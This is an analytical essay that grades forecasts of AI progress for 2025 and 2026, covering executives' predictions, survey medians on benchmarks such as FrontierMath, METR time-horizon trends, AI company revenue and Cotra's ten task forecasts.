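On the strict readings, four company leaders forecast too much too soon, with Amodei wrong about code, Weil about errands, Zuckerberg about mid-level engineers and Musk about AI that is smarter than any person. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and judged the leaders only slightly too optimistic. As a rule of thumb, Todd suggests that what they expected in six months took six to 18 months.

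The rule fits the two 2025 forecasts that later came true. Amodei allowed up to six months for AI to write 90% of code, and Anthropic took 14 to 18 months to reach that share. Altman said AI would "maybe" take first place in competitive programming, and it did so about half a year late. But nobody can measure a delay until the event has happened, so a rule like this leaves out forecasts that never come true.

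OpenAI's projection of its own revenue is the best counterexample. As *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* records, the company projected in September 2024 that it would take in $11.6 billion over the whole of 2025. If annualized revenue grows at a steady percentage rate from a to b over a year, the total for the year is

(b − a) / ln(b / a)

If annualized revenue started at $5.5 billion and grew at a constant percentage rate, a total of $11.6 billion for the year implies about $21 billion at the end of it. This is a more natural assumption than the straight-line growth that gave $17.7 billion, and the actual figure was about $20 billion. OpenAI's sales forecast was therefore almost exactly right, although its executives were too optimistic that year about what its agents would do for customers.

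Incentives may explain the difference. A company that misses a revenue projection has to answer to its investors, but an executive who talks up agents on a podcast risks very little and may attract customers. This is a guess, and the way forecasts were selected could produce the same pattern. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers what it calls the "loudest" predictions. Only one of its five settled forecasts came true, and Altman, Amodei and Musk account for three of the four misses. Altman's miss is his sentence about agents joining the workforce, which he hedged with "may". The five do not include his less striking but correct forecast that people would spend their time in 2025 much as they had in 2024.

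There is stronger evidence that superforecasters expect too little of AI. Todd also found that they and the general public had underestimated AI the most, with AI experts in between. But superforecasters had done better than the specialists on climate technology, where progress was slow, and about as well over the whole tournament. Perhaps superforecasters expect less change than specialists do, which works on most subjects but not on fast-moving ones. If so, raising their AI forecasts would help only while AI keeps moving fast.

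### What o3 did to the FrontierMath forecasts

OpenAI announced o3's results while AI Digest's survey was open, which created a natural experiment. The announcement raised the best known score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%. According to the AI Futures Project, 138 of the 413 people on the leaderboard answered before the announcement and 275 after it. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high afterwards.

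These figures must be percentage points, because o3's score of 24% had already exceeded the early median. If that median had been too low by 30% of the outcome, it would have been about 28%. So the early respondents expected about 11%, the later ones about 51%, and the outcome was 40.7%.

A single announcement moved the median by about 40 points and reversed the direction of the error. The overall median of 40% was close to the outcome only because it combined a group that was far too low with one that was somewhat too high. Whether the survey seems too pessimistic or too optimistic on this question therefore depends on which week's responses are graded. The people who answered in January may have differed from those who answered in early December, but that is unlikely to explain a 40-point gap.

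The later respondents seem to have assumed that the jump would continue. They expected a gain of 27 points over o3's score, but the actual gain was about 17. Epoch AI's reviewer made a similar mistake, predicting in May 2025 that the best score would clearly pass 50% by December. The reviewer later thought they had given o3 too much weight.

### Longer and shorter horizons

Part of the gap between the 2022 forecasts and the one-year forecasts comes from compounding. When a quantity keeps doubling, a small error in its estimated growth rate becomes a large error in its predicted level over a long enough period.

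METR's time horizons show how this works. The seven-month doubling trend from March 2025 had a log error of −0.8 at the end of that year. Extending the same trend to 20 November 2026 gives

60 minutes · 2^(634/207) ≈ 501 minutes

or about 8.4 hours. On that date Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours. The log error is now −1.7, about twice as large after about twice as long. In both cases the trend fell short by a little under one doubling a year. METR made the 27-hour measurement on new, harder tasks, so the match is looser than it looks, but the forecast doesn't seem to have become more biased with time. The same error in the growth rate had longer to accumulate.

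Some long-range forecasts have also done well. In one survey, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed their predictions and judged them "just right" overall. Prieto found no relationship between a forecast's horizon and its accuracy.

Forecasters underestimated AI even over short horizons. In August 2025 Todd forecast that the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 would be 32%, which was higher than most forecasters expected. The best score was about 40% four months later. Todd also forecast a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025.

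The date of a forecast may matter more than its horizon. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that several measures of progress sped up at about the time companies released the first reasoning models in 2024. Forecasts made in 2022 about 2025 spanned that change, while the first six years covered by the older survey's forecasts ended before it. This would mean the 2022 forecasts were too low because one surprise affected them all. To separate the effects of date and horizon, a grader would need forecasts made on the same day for several deadlines, and few people publish those.

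In AI Digest's survey, respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than the rest, but the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly (p = 0.39). If the groups were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 39% of the time.

Epoch AI points out that someone can expect human-level AI to take decades and still expect benchmark scores to rise quickly, because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to what matters. It describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued publicly for longer timelines.

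### Benchmarks, revenue, use and public concern

The usual summary of AI Digest's survey is that respondents were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public concern. Whether benchmarks were the easiest subject to forecast depends on how error is measured. The table gives the error for four benchmarks in points and as a base-2 log error, using the odds s/(1 − s) for a score s. For revenue and public concern, the log error compares the amounts themselves.

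| Question | Error in points | Log error |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | +7.1 | +0.8 |
| Cybench | −20 | −1.5 |
| OSWorld | −12.6 | −0.8 |
| FrontierMath | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Revenue | Not applicable | −0.9 |
| Public concern | +1.4 | +1.7 |

The four benchmark errors average 0.8 in size, hardly better than the 0.9 for revenue. The smallest is for the FrontierMath median that came from mixing two groups. The forecast for RE-Bench, which isn't scored as a percentage, was a success. Benchmarks differ in that their errors went in both directions, so no simple correction would have improved all of them.

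For revenue, by contrast, the survey, Metaculus and *AI 2027* were all too low. The survey's outdated starting value may account for up to half of its miss, and Metaculus copied the survey's questions. Forecasts of economic measures aren't always too low, though. In Prieto's data, which mostly predate ChatGPT, the crowd slightly overestimated economic indicators such as technology companies' market value, but the difference could have been chance.

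Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who wrote that AI models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines predict. However, AI revenue grew faster than either group had forecast, which is a problem for this view.

Every forecast of public concern about technology was too high, including those from AI Digest's respondents, Cotra and the scenario. But these forecasters read one another and mostly worry about AI themselves, so their shared error counts as roughly one observation of bias.

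The evidence that forecasters overestimate everyday use is weak. It consists of executives' statements, and the one comparable crowd forecast was too low. Todd, a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel, reports that most forecasters expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025. The actual share was 5.7%. The overestimates of agents' effect on work may therefore reflect who made the forecasts rather than their subject.

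### How few independent observations a year supplies

Four of AI Digest's five benchmark medians were too low, two of them only slightly. If each median had been equally likely to be too high or too low, at least four of the five would have missed in the same direction 37.5% of the time, so this result is not evidence of bias.

The five results also overlap. Epoch AI notes that scores on these benchmarks are correlated, perhaps because they all reflect the same underlying ability. If n results have an average correlation of ρ with one another, they carry about as much information as

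n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

independent results. Nobody has measured the correlation between the forecasting errors, but if it were 0.5, the five benchmarks would be worth 1.7 independent observations.

Suppose forecasters underestimate AI on 70% of questions. A grader would need about 47 independent outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. At three outcomes a year, that would take about 16 years, and the forecasters would surely change in that time. It would be more practical to ask more questions about unrelated topics that rarely appear in surveys, such as freelance work, restaurant bookings and customer service.

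### Did the patterns hold in 2026?

A pattern that someone finds in 2025 data is more credible if it also appears in data they hadn't seen. In January, Cotra published forecasts for the end of 2026 that provide a good test. Planned Obsolescence gives a median of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. The table compares this with other forecasts, using METR's November figure of 27 hours. In late 2025, Redwood Research had extended METR's trend to argue that Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 was only about 6% likely to come true.

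| Forecast | Made | Time horizon | Log error against 27 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every seven months | March 2025 | 8.4 hours by 20 November 2026 | −1.7 |
| Redwood Research's trend | Late 2025 | 16 hours by the end of 2026 | −0.8 |
| Cotra's median | January 2026 | 24 hours by the end of 2026 | −0.2 |
| Doubling every four months | March 2025 | 37 hours by 20 November 2026 | +0.5 |

Cotra's forecast was closest, but even it had fallen behind before its deadline. METR now puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The time horizons themselves are much less certain than their growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that changing how METR treats human completion times moved the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would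 put the true value between about 12 and 62 hours, a range that excludes only the seven-month trend.

Revenue forecasts were too low again. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that they had passed $100 billion by July. Cotra's median of $110 billion for those two companies and xAI will probably be too low, although Cotra's range extended to $300 billion. *AI 2027* forecast $38 billion for its leading company in September, when Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $65 billion. Todd's median of $225 billion may not be too low.

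Errors in benchmark forecasts were mixed for 2025, but forecasts for 2026 were much too low, at least in mathematics. Cotra expected roughly 80% on FrontierMath's first three tiers by December 2026, and the best score was 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds, Aidan McLau's 60% forecast that an OpenAI model would do this in 2025 was about nine months early, and much closer than the researchers' forecast. Marcus, whose forecasts for 2025 had held up well, had called a similar prediction by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, "pure fantasy".

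#### Cotra's ten tasks

Cotra also chose two tasks in each of five areas, giving AI about an 80% chance of managing one by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing the other. In August, Planned Obsolescence (2026) published Cotra's review of where the tasks stood on the 13th.

| Area | About 80% likely | About 20% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Playing video games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player after 50 hours of Slay the Spire 2: not done |
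| Planning | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: not done |
| Video | Four-minute story without glaring faults: close | Ten-minute film fit for a festival: not done |
| Game design | Simple two-hour visual novel: probably done | Ten-hour game as good as an admired one: not done |
| Mathematics | Hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad: done | Paper fit for a top journal: ambiguous |

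Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than forecast, but the number of completed tasks doesn't establish this on its own. The forecast probabilities add up to five tasks by 31 December. By mid-August, 60% of the time had passed, so a steady rate would give three. Two had clearly happened, or four on a generous count. The estimate depends on Cotra's judgment of how early each task was achieved, and AI models did much of the checking.

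The differences between areas are more informative. Mathematics was well ahead of the forecast, while planning and video were roughly on schedule. This fits Epoch AI's finding that progress sped up most clearly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Cotra warns that tasks chosen because they are easy to specify are also easier for AI, so the average probably makes AI look better than it is. The journal paper illustrates the problem. AI agents had found more than a dozen new results, but several people doubted that the agents could explain them well enough to write the paper.

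#### Uplift and real work

*AI 2027* greatly overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research (uplift) in 2025, but in November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that their later forecasts had been too low. They started from METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI, and calculated a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI, five months ahead of the scenario. Their most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, had given such a speedup less than a 4% chance, a log-score penalty of more than 4.6 bits. The miss could be much milder, because METR would not have been surprised by any overall rate from 1.3 to three times the historical one. Still, lowering these forecasters' uplift estimates to correct for the 2025 error would have made their 2026 forecasts worse.

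The scenario's time horizons showed the opposite pattern. At the end of 2025 they were on pace with a central path from the authors' model, which reaches about three working weeks (120 hours) at 80% success by the end of 2026, according to the AI Futures Project. In October 2026, Todd's forecast of six hours seemed on track. The path curves upward so steeply that it could match actual results for most of a year and then overshoot them by a factor of about 20.

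Even accurate forecasts of time horizons may exaggerate what agents can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with those observed in data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as the observed horizons at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. Critics replied that Anthropic might be far ahead of both companies and that some of the internal tasks might have been impossible for anyone. Those objections could explain part of the gap, but to explain all of it they would have to account for at least a 33-fold difference.
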